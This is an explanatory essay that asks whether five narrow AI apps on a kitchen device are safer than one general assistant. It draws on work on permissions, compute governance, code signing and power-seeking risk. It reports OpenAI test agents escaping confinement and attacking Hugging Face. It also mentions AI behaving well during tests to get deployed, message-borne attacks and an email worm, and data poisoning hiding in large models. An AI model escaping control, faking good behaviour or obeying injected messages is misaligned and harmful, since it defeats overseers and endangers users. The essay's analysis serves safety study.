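# Is a general-purpose platform running narrow AI apps safer than a single general AI system?

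## The two designs and what "safer" means

Households, offices and hospitals can run artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. On a platform, general-purpose hardware with an operating system runs many different apps, each containing an AI program for one job. In the other design, a single general system handles nearly every kind of request itself. Researchers who worry about powerful AI have often recommended narrow programs over general ones, reasoning that a program with few abilities has few ways to do damage. This is partly right, but how much safer the apps are depends on which underlying components they share and what sort of damage one wants to avoid.

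A family might use a device on the kitchen counter to manage its mail, calendar, banking, door locks and a grandmother's medication. In the platform design, five apps share the device, one for each job. In the other design, the device runs one assistant that does all five jobs. The difference shows when a request involves more than one job. For example, the pharmacy might write that a refill is ready and a courier can bring it at four. With five apps, someone in the family reads the message, enters the visit in the calendar, pays the bill and unlocks the door when the courier rings. The assistant can do all of this on one instruction. It then works as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

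### The layers

Both versions of the device consist of the same six layers, and the designs part ways at some of them only.

| Layer | Five narrow apps | One assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One device with a general-purpose processor | The same device |
| Operating system | Starts and stops each app, keeps their data apart | Starts and stops one program |
| Model | Five small models, or one large model behind all five | One large model |
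| App | Five, each with a short list of tasks | One, with an open-ended list |
| Permissions | A separate set for each app | All of them in one program |
| User | Picks the app and carries information between apps | States a goal in one place |

The two designs do not differ at the hardware level. A processor consists of fixed circuits that each do one elementary operation, and combinations of these operations can compute any computable function, as El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) point out in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. A device sold with five narrow apps could therefore also run a general AI assistant, given enough memory and speed.

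The model layer is harder to see from outside. A developer may train a small model for one job, or may build the app on a base model, a broadly trained model that serves many apps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that developers now commonly import a large language model as a ready-made component, and they suspect that this convenience leaves developers with less understanding of their own systems. So the five apps the family sees on the screen may all run on a single model.

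A permission is a right, granted by the operating system or the user, to read certain data or take certain actions. Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in security engineering, each component gets only the rights its task requires. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this strictly. They argue that a trained model in use should have its input data and the computing hardware it needs, but no access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. In the kitchen, the mail app needs a network connection, but the model inside it that sorts the letters does not. The list of necessary rights is also easy to write for the lock app. But the principle restricts the assistant very little, because the assistant might have to do any of the five jobs at any moment and so needs the rights for all of them.

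### Where the comparison comes from

The preference for narrow programs grew out of a dispute about whether anyone should build general AI. In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considered research on programs that sort mail or check spelling to be ethical and to pose no risk to humanity's survival. He considered it unethical to research artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines that can solve every kind of problem and improve themselves. He proposed boards of experts, like those that review medical research, to decide whether each project was a limited-domain system or might lead to AGI. The last chapter of his 2015 book *Artificial Superintelligence* argues that AI for single domains can deliver most of the benefits anyone can think of, without AGI.

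Others looked for ways to build highly capable AI from narrow parts. A 2015 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute outlined methods for building specialised problem-solvers that would pose little risk yet outperform people in their own fields, and suggested that sets of them might be combined. In a 2019 report for the same institute, Eric Drexler developed a related picture of advanced AI as a collection of services. In his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre calls for controllable "Tool AI" in place of AGI and argues that Tool AI could supply almost everything humanity wants. Yampolskiy has since hardened his position. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he asked for a permanent ban on general superintelligence but welcomed narrow systems, including superhuman ones, for work such as curing particular diseases.

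Most of this literature is about superintelligence, a machine that outthinks all of humanity. A kitchen assistant is general in the number of jobs it does, but it is far less capable than that, so an argument against building a superintelligence does not settle whether a family should buy a kitchen assistant.

### Narrow and general

A review board of the kind Yampolskiy proposed would need a way to tell narrow AI from general AI, and finding one has proved difficult. His own test was whether a system can move to another domain without a redesign. Deep Blue, the chess computer, cannot sort mail however often someone demonstrates it, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, cannot drive a car. A person can learn to cook, drive or look after children with a little teaching. Yet Yampolskiy (2016) also described Watson as "capable of mastering any domain of knowledge". Both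 remarks can be true, since driving takes more than knowledge, but whether Watson is narrow or general then depends on what counts as a domain. The test is also less useful now, because turning a mail sorter into a recipe writer may take only a new paragraph of instructions if the app runs on a base model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several other measures of generality, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, which treats a system as more general the more varied its uses are. They object that the result depends on how a use is described. In their example, a social media company uses a language model to translate its users' messages. The use could be described as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next word from a text and a request to translate it. The model looks very general under the broadest description and very specialised under the most exact one, although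 the software is the same. Under the broadest description, simple routines that encrypt data or convert it from one format to another also look very general, and these have even more uses.

Money is no better a measure of generality. According to a leaked document cited by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft privately treated a system as AGI if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, BlackRock's Aladdin, software that managed $21.6 trillion in assets in 2020, would probably count as more general than any chatbot.

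They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks, and specialised if the number is small and the tasks are well specified. This classification doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so a content recommender with trillions of parameters can still be specialised, just as a large company can sell only one service even though it also has accountants and a personnel department. A narrow app, then, is an AI program that outside users can ask to do only one task or a few well-specified ones.

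Counting functions works well for the lock app, which has perhaps two, and tolerably for the calendar, but it works poorly for language models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions that a program offers to other software, though they concede that this is not fully rigorous. A language model may offer only one such function, continuing a text, and so count as narrow, even though a user can ask it for a poem, a tax return or a computer virus. One has to count the requests that the system will actually carry out, which for a mail app with a text box means trying to make it do something other than mail.

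Other papers draw the line elsewhere. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose AI as systems that perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. This includes the base model behind a mail app, even if the family can ask the app only for mail. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) classifies every existing AI system, including large language models, as narrow AI and reserves "general" for machines with autonomous learning, consciousness and emotions. Under that definition the kitchen assistant is narrow too, which leaves no general system to compare. It is more useful here to classify systems by what users can ask for, because designers can change what users can ask for and it affects what an outsider can make the device do.

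It does not account for how much each task matters. The lock app has one function that lets a burglar in. The banking app may do nothing except send money, but money can buy many other things.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

The device can cause harm in three ways. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when the medication app reads 5.0 milligrams as 50. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, as when a thief sends the family a message that tricks the software into opening the door. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system. A design change can reduce one of these risks while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. For a fair comparison, both designs must also do the same jobs, because a device that does two of the five jobs will be safer than one that does all five, for reasons unrelated to how its makers divided the software.

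Narrowness has its clearest effect on accidents. Yampolskiy's example on The Great Simplification is a tool that books flights. A tester can list in advance the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a departure later than the day the traveller has to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does original physics. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that engineers can test a narrow system by itself and replace it with a better version without rebuilding the rest. But it says that how predictable such a system is depends on its inputs resembling the training data. That condition can fail overnight if a pharmacy changes its labels. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to how people build them, with bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs.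 It recommends such tools wherever they are viable, but says that in many cases they will not be, because the data are missing or the cost is too high.

Five well-tested apps can still cause an accident when they are used together. If a doctor's message changes the grandmother's dose and the mail app has no link to the medication app, a tired relative has to copy the new dose across and may get it wrong. A single assistant might have noticed the change. Testing each app alone would never reveal the problem, because each app worked correctly.

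The risk of misuse depends heavily on permissions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that when each component holds only the rights it needs, an attacker who takes over one component gains only that component's rights. They also describe how this protection fails in two systems that are narrow, judged by the number of tasks they perform. If a program sends a language model's text as an email reply without checking it, an attacker can use the model to spread a worm from inbox to inbox, even though the model itself is only allowed to produce text. A recommendation algorithm only suggests what to watch or read, but it can do political damage on a large scale if it amplifies hate speech and people act on it.

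Advocates of narrow AI claim that its biggest safety advantage is a lower risk of losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers systems with all three the hardest to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but the document rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality is low. Such a car could still run someone over, and a criminal could still use it to deliver a bomb. The rating is a judgement about a car that does not exist yet, but it is plausible because a car that can only drive would have few ways to resist its owners. General agents have already given some cause for concern. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confinement and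 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said the incident confirmed a warning he had published in 2012. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out, so this was not a lasting loss of control.

### Two senses of "weak point"

People on both sides of the argument cite the fact that a platform has several weak points. The phrase covers places where a system can break down or an attacker can get in, as well as places where the owners can stop the system.

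The platform has more places where something can fail, but also more places where the family can stop the system. Its five apps may come from five developers, any of whom could have been careless, and each app needs its own updates. The assistant has one developer, who can put the whole security budget into one product. But if the lock app starts behaving oddly at night, the family can withdraw its permission to open the door and leave the medication reminders running. Withdrawing a single permission from the assistant may work too, but if the fault lies in the assistant itself, the family has to switch off all five services, which they have reason to put off because the grandmother relies on the medication reminders. In 2013, Yampolskiy quoted a much darker version of this worry from the manifesto of the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, in which people come to depend on machines so completely that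 turning them off would amount to suicide.

Which of the two senses matters more depends largely on isolation, the technical separation that stops one app from reading or changing what belongs to another. With good isolation, an attacker who breaks into the calendar app learns when the family is away but can't reach the other apps. If isolation is poor, any of the five apps leads to the other four, so the family is as exposed as it would be with a general system, and an attacker has five ways in instead of one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's cloud email service as a warning about connected services, because it may have endangered every Microsoft customer, even those who used only some of the services, as well as the American institutions the intruders were targeting.

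The two designs share some weak points. All five apps run on one operating system and one processor, and so does the assistant. An intruder who controls the operating system can grant himself any permission, and a power cut stops the whole system.

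## What the hardware decides and what the software decides

Both designs can run on the same kitchen device, and how dangerous a household device is depends mostly on its software. The hardware still matters because it sets some limits that no program can get around. Governments that restrict sales of AI chips evidently also think hardware matters.

### One machine, any program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared a digital computer to a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules and gets a different book for each new job. The machine's store holds both the numbers and the rules. An executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two stored numbers, and a control unit makes sure the machine follows the rules in the right order. Some rules make the machine repeat earlier steps until a condition holds, so a short list of rules can produce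 a very long calculation.

Because the rules sit in the store, giving the machine a new job only means changing what the store contains. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computing. The computer still needs enough storage and speed, and someone has to write a new program for every machine it is to imitate. The material makes no difference in principle. Turing considered Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for an entirely mechanical computer equivalent to the electronic machine then running at Manchester, although Babbage's would have been about a hundred times slower.

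The kitchen device's circuits therefore don't distinguish between a general agent and a calculator. A general-purpose processor isn't dangerous in itself (the family's microwave oven has one), but it doesn't keep the platform narrow either, because anyone who can install another app can install a general one.

### How much model fits

Turing's conditions about storage and speed are where the hardware matters. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a simple sum gives the memory they need:

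memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers often compress a finished model to 4 bits per parameter, which somewhat reduces its quality. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which a good phone can hold. A model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB, far more than ordinary household devices have. Turing guessed that a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough for a computer to pass as human fairly often in a five-minute conversation, and the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 times as much.

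A running model needs memory for more than its parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated how large a model fits on a single gaming graphics card. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of models compressed to 4 bits, and about 2 GB for the software that runs the model. It also allowed roughly 7 GB for a cache of intermediate results, assuming a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a card with 32 GB that costs under $2,500, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and at 20,000 tokens the cache grows to about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

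Memory also limits speed. The device has to read all of an ordinary model's parameters once for every token it produces. If its memory delivers 100 GB per second, it can read a 4 GB model 25 times a second and produce at most about 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough for conversation. The trillion-parameter model could run from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second, but if it used all its parameters for each token, every token would take 100 seconds. The device can run that model in Turing's sense, but the family would wait hours for a short reply.

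The same arithmetic limits the number of copies. If each of the five apps has its own 8-billion-parameter model and all five must be ready at once, the models take up 20 GB. One shared model needs only 4 GB, plus a cache for each app, so manufacturers have a reason to run all five apps on a single base model. In data centres, the limit on copies is loosening quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting chips understates the growth in the number of agents people can run.

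Weak enough hardware would certainly prevent a general AI from running, but it would also rule out some useful narrow apps. The Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for a list of 20,000 English words, let alone their meanings. No program could make it hold a fluent conversation or summarise a family's mail.

### How soon good models reach cheap hardware

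A higher ceiling, with room for useful narrow apps, would keep the device narrow only if general abilities required a huge model. In 2023 this was roughly true. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take 900 GB at 4 bits. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 per cent. Mistral 7B, a small model from the same year, scored 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. By May 2025, a DeepSeek model small enough to fit on the kitchen device scored 61 per cent with 8.2 billion parameters, about one two-hundredth as many as GPT-4.

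Epoch AI published its latest measurement of this trend in August 2025. It compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models anywhere, and estimated how many months the gaming-card models lagged behind.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
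| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, which fits that warning. But the small models' LM Arena scores were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

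Newer figures cover open-weight models of all sizes, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Many of these models are too big to run on a gaming card, so home users presumably have to wait longer for the same capabilities.

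Improvements in software account for much of this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, tracks the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run. The laptop had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 points. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, which reads too much into a test score, but the improvement is large. The kitchen device is probably closer to a phone than to such a laptop. The investor Tom Tunguz counted 23 months until a model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o, though only on one programming test.

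A memory limit keeps the very best models off a kitchen device for a year or two, but it doesn't exclude general models, because a mediocre assistant that will attempt any request is still general. Such an assistant may even be a worse choice than the best models for managing medication.

### The network, the sensors and the motors

All of this assumes that the model runs on the device. A device with an internet connection can use a model too large for its own memory. It sends the request to a data centre, where the trillion-parameter model writes the reply, and it needs only enough memory for the text. Even the cheapest processor can do this. The hardware that limits the assistant then belongs to another company, which also chooses the model and can replace it or switch it off. A maker who wants the device's own memory to limit the assistant has to leave out the network connection, but mail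 and banking would be useless without one.

Sensors and motors set a different kind of limit on what software can do. Without a camera, the assistant can't watch the family at breakfast. No program, however capable, can open a front door whose lock has no motor. A pill dispenser that holds only one day's doses can't release a week's supply by mistake. The maker can be sure of these limits without understanding the model, and they apply equally to five apps and to one assistant. They don't help much when software can do harm through information alone. A thief who controls the banking app can empty the account without using a motor. Software with a network connection may also be able to reach cameras and motors in other buildings.

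### The case for controlling the chips

The case for compute governance, the control of AI through the computing hardware it needs, is stronger than the kitchen comparison suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for controlling AI through hardware. Training a large model takes a physical site that uses a lot of power, so inspectors can detect it. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips through export controls and licences. And regulators can measure the number of operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act already does this, setting extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A finished model is much harder to control, since anyone who has the file can copy it.

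A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, far below the EU's threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that better methods also improve the largest models, so a control scheme only needs to govern the most capable models at any given time and can stop controlling older capabilities. The paper also considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time on a large number of home computers, so inspectors can concentrate on data centres. This is a reasonable answer if the worry is losing control of the most capable systems,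 but it leaves household devices uncontrolled, because they run less advanced models.

Designers disagree about how the controls should work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests chips that shut down a large cluster, remotely or automatically, when it exceeds a set threshold. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts everyone else who shares the machines. It recommends chips that normally run at full speed, with a mechanism "below the model's reach" that can slow them by degrees. Placing the mechanism there makes hardware attractive against a loss of control, because a program has no means of removing the limit.

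Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but its counters are a debugging aid that people can access through the chip's firmware. A more secure proposal would spread 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Nobody has shown a working prototype of such on-chip metering. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years to become widespread.

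A few proposals do cover home hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards, as well as chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones efficiently. Such a chip would run a downloaded general assistant as easily as five narrow apps. Chip controls mainly affect which models exist and who can train them. They could make both kitchen designs safer by keeping the most dangerous models out of circulation, but that isn't a reason for the family to choose one design over the other.

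### Microwave ovens and water heaters

If the hardware permits both kinds of software, buyers and manufacturers will decide which kind it runs. Based on the history of electronics, Liron Shapira (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, expects general AI to displace narrow AI. In the 1970s, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that could play only Breakout. Manufacturers later switched to general-purpose chips with a program for each game, even for games simple enough to run on dedicated circuits. The same thing happened with microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes. Shapira points out that a modern toothbrush has the same basic design as the Apollo guidance computer, a general-purpose chip with a program written for the job.

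Shapira calls an AI "goal-complete" if it accepts any goal as input and produces actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. Such an AI could pursue the goal of any narrower AI, much as Turing's universal machine can run any other machine's program. Shapira argues that general-purpose chips spread because so many tools turned out to be clumsy ways of processing information. He thinks most tools are also clumsy ways of getting the world into a desired state, and that goal-complete AI will replace them for that reason.

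One commenter on the post objected that no system does better than acting at random when averaged over every conceivable goal. Others answered that people care about only a small and orderly subset of those goals. This is a fair answer, but the definition then depends mostly on what "effectively" means, and Shapira concedes that the power to achieve goals is hard to measure.

A computer engineer made a more practical objection. General-purpose chips took over because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable, so a product loses nothing when its chip performs some unnecessary steps. AI models are not that reliable, and the engineer expected designers not to give them control until they were. Designers are cautious even with much simpler parts. In a water heater the engineer had examined, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) switched the heating element, and the designer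 had added a thermal fuse in case the chip failed and left the element on. Similarly, a factory can bolt a robot arm to a fixed mount and isolate its electronics, so that even hostile software can affect only what the arm can reach. The engineer had also worked on a self-driving car in which a microcontroller took control away from the AI model under certain conditions. Where a general model was useful, the engineer would use it to train a smaller, narrow model with restricted inputs and frozen parameters.

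Shapira replied that a sensible designer would have fitted the fuse to a simpler circuit as well, and that a general AI would end up at least as reliable as the narrow ones it replaced. He said people would let it drive a bus if it crashed less often than human drivers. He accepted that specialised hardware is still used where it saves money, as in Bitcoin mining.

Since then, some users have been less patient than the engineer expected. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and run programs with considerable freedom, had recently been doubling about every month. Shapira seems to be right that people will adopt general AI long before anyone can guarantee its behaviour. But his example of the microwave oven shows that a narrow product can contain a general component. Microwaves have had general-purpose chips for decades and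 still only heat food, because they have a few buttons and their owners can't install anything. An app with a text box and a general model behind it has no such limits unless someone builds them.

A barrier should work like the fuse, which protects the house because the program in the heater can't change it. Some software limits also work this way if they run on a different computer from the program they restrict. For example, if the bank caps transfers at $200 a day on its own computers, neither the banking app nor the assistant can raise the cap, even if a thief persuades them to try.

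### Keeping general software off the device

The company that controls the operating system can try to keep the platform narrow by deciding which programs may run, usually by requiring signed code. The company keeps a secret key and builds a matching public key into the device. When it approves an app, it computes a short fingerprint of the app's file and signs it with the secret key. Before starting the app, the device recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the app doesn't start. The device has to check its operating system in the same way when it switches on, since an intruder who could replace the operating system could remove the checks. Apple's iPhones and most games consoles work roughly like this.

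A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the file does. To check what it does, the company needs app review, in which people and testing programs examine each app before the company signs it. Reviewers can catch a calendar app that requests permission to open the door. It is much harder for them to prove that an app will never do anything except its stated job. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program.

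Reviewers also have to check the models an app uses. A model's parameters are data, so an app could pass review and later download a far more general model without changing any signed code. To prevent this, the company would have to require signatures on model files too. An app that calls a remote model is a worse problem, because the operator of the data centre can replace that model without touching the device. The company would have to limit which servers each app may contact and inspect what runs on them, or ban remote models altogether.

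Some apps also have to run other people's programs. A web browser does this on almost every page, and it would also let the family open any chatbot on the internet. Even tools that nobody designed for programming can turn out to be universal computers. Shapira quotes the essayist Gwern, who cites the styling language of web pages as an example and thinks it is hard to write a useful system that isn't universal. A platform that reliably kept general AI out would therefore have no browser, few scripting features and a short list of permitted servers.

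A family gives up a lot if the machine they paid for runs only apps the company has signed. They couldn't write a small program of their own or install one from a neighbour, and an independent developer with a safer medication app would have to wait for approval from a company that may sell a competing one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could be used to watch legitimate researchers, hold back commercial competitors or deny people computing for political reasons, and whoever signs the apps could be tempted to do the same. It recommends open standards that work across manufacturers, so that no single vendor has control. On the kitchen device, this could mean published review criteria and more than one body entitled to approve apps, though each additional body could also approve something it shouldn't. Signing also doesn't restrain the company, which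 can approve its own general assistant whenever it likes and deliver it to every kitchen as an update.

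## What a narrow scope takes away from a single app

If the company that signs the apps keeps general software off the kitchen device, each of the five apps does only one job. That narrow scope could make each app safer than the assistant. The app lacks most of the skills a harmful plan would require, and its jobs are short and use few resources. Its makers can specify what it should do and test whether it does it. Attackers also have fewer ways to exploit it, because it learns from fewer kinds of data and responds to fewer kinds of input. These benefits vary with the job and are smallest when the job itself is dangerous.

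### Missing skills

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the fear that people will build AI systems that plan ahead, understand the world well and pursue the wrong goals. Such a system would have a reason to seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith first put the chance that this would permanently ruin humanity's future by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to above 10 per cent a year later.

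A system would probably need several different skills to escape human control, such as hacking, persuasion and raising money. Carlsmith therefore suggests building systems that are good at as few things as possible. An AI that excels at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than one that excels at all of them, and about as useful for curing cancer. He adds that a less capable system is easier to predict and correct, and has more to gain from cooperating with people because it would struggle to take or keep power.

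Other safeguards are also more reliable when an app lacks the skills to get around them. Carlsmith compares controlling an AI to hiring a contractor called Bob. The employer pays Bob but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. Withholding access achieves little if Bob is a good enough hacker. Similarly, refusing the calendar app permission to open the door works better if the app can't break into the operating system.

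The cancer example is a thought experiment, and the skills in it may be hard to separate. Modern research involves a lot of programming, and so does hacking. Curing a disease also takes persuasion and money, though people can supply those. Aguirre says in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI to be a nuclear physicist, because human nuclear physicists could use better tools. He accepts that some cures would take longer this way and considers the delay a real drawback. Carlsmith makes a case for specialised systems but also lists several practical advantages of general ones.

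A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reached a similar view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They name three ingredients that make an agent dangerous: the actions open to it, a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A chess program prefers winning to losing and may play brilliantly, but it can act only by moving pieces on a board. They claim that a system needs all three to cause the disasters they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

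A narrow agent, such as a program that drives a car, still has a goal. Its developers limit its intelligence by training it on data for one task, or by training it to reproduce part of what a general model can do. They can also restrict its actions to its own field. Bengio and colleagues say people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if these limits make the risk small enough, but they warn that several such agents could collude. The limit on actions is easier to rely on than the limit on knowledge, because a developer can read through a list of permitted actions, while it is hard to show that a model doesn't know something.

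Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, considers AI most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, the same overlap that the *2026 Singapore Consensus* uses. Systems with only one of the three worry him least. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligent). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he expects managing them to take a major effort. He wants nobody to build systems with all three.

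By this count, the kitchen assistant is general and fairly autonomous, and splitting it into five apps removes the generality but not the autonomy. But the count leaves out what a system is for, so a bot that fires a weapon has as many of the properties as a bot that bids for furniture. Aguirre acknowledges that being a tool doesn't make an AI safe, and compares such tools to a chainsaw.

### Short jobs and small budgets

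Narrow jobs often end quickly. The banking app pays a bill in a few seconds, and a plan that took until next year to work wouldn't help. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals might well make AI safer. A system with long-term goals has more time to gain power and use it. It also has more reason to set those goals aside for a while, for example by behaving well during tests so that people will deploy it. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting a system plan only a short way ahead, so that it can't work out complicated and dangerous schemes.

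Short jobs are also less prone to accidents. Aguirre points out that a 20-step job succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97 per cent reliable (0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54). At the same reliability, a three-step job succeeds 91 per cent of the time. Dividing the pharmacy errand among five apps doesn't reduce the total number of steps, but someone in the family sees each part's result before starting the next and may catch a mistake.

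The operating system can also limit how much processor time and money an app can use. The calendar needs little processor time and no money, so it could work normally under a limit that would cripple the assistant. An attacker who took over the calendar would have to work within the same limit.

A narrow job can still require long-term planning, as when a program manages a pension fund and has to plan decades ahead. Carlsmith expects plenty of demand for systems with long-term goals, because people will want to automate factories, companies and scientific experiments. He also doubts that developers can reliably produce short-term goals, since training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce long-term ones. Even with short-term goals, a very capable system could do a lot of harm quickly.

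Developers can also set time limits for general systems. They could make the assistant start every request with an empty memory, but it would then forget the grandmother's new dose.

### Writing down what the app should do

Conventional software rarely does kinds of tasks its programmers didn't design it to do. Aguirre's example is a chess program, which may find a move that no human could have predicted but won't do anything except play chess. He says narrow AI is similar, because its individual results may be surprising but they stay within an expected range of tasks. General models can also surprise their developers with the kinds of things they do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and it developed abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted.

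When engineers know the range, they can write a specification, an exact statement of what a component should do and what it can't do safely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this the main benefit of specialisation. With a specification, engineers can sometimes prove a component correct instead of only testing it. Many programming languages already do this in a limited way. If a programmer declares that a function takes a date and returns a number, the computer can reject code that breaks the rule before anyone runs it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point to SHA-256, a function that computes the kind of fingerprint companies use to sign apps. Because it does only one thing, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and nearly all complex modern software relies on it.

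Aguirre wants comparable guarantees for AI. By a guarantee he means the probability of some event and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other dangerous industries already calculate and publish such figures. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. So far, programmers can produce such proofs only for simple properties of quite short programs.

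The lock app might qualify. Its maker could put a few lines of ordinary code between the AI model and the motor, then prove that this code turns the motor only if someone has entered a valid number in the last 30 seconds. The proof would hold whatever the model did, as long as no other program could control the motor.

The model itself is much harder to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that learning systems are poorly suited to this kind of checking. They also list single jobs that are extremely hard to specify, including drafting email, translating and recommending content. Some of these are too complicated to describe exactly. A formal description of many tasks might take more than a million lines of code, and even the EU's AI Act, at 144 pages, is far from formal. With other tasks, people disagree about the right answer. One family member may find a draft reply friendly while another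 finds it rude. Although the mail app is narrow, its maker can't prove that its emails are good, and neither can the assistant's maker. For such tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws.

A model may learn something other than what was specified, even when the specification is exact. Carlsmith describes a program that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and it will then go to the arrow in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. To catch this error, testers have to think of moving the arrow, even when the job is this narrow.

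Narrow design can itself cause accidents. Aguirre concedes that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases because they are narrow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare overspecialised tools to a deer hindered by its heavy antlers. A medication app designed around pills might mishandle a prescription for patches, which a general assistant would at least recognise.

### Poisoned data and hostile requests

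El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large general models are harder to secure than small specialised ones because general models have more parameters, learn from more varied data and accept longer inputs. The evidence for these reasons ranges from mathematical proof to intuition.

The number of parameters matters for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. The leading defences mostly amount to removing outliers, the examples that look very different from the rest. With many parameters, honest examples also look very different from one another, so the poisoned ones don't stand out. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, give a formula for how far they scatter. During training, each example suggests a change to every parameter. If one person's suggestions follow a bell curve, the average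 of them typically misses the true value by

typical error = σ × √(d ÷ m)

where d is the number of parameters, m is the number of examples from that person and σ is the spread of the suggestions for a single parameter. With 10,000 examples, the error is 10σ for a model with one million parameters and about 894σ for a model with 8 billion. An attacker can hide much more easily in the larger scatter.

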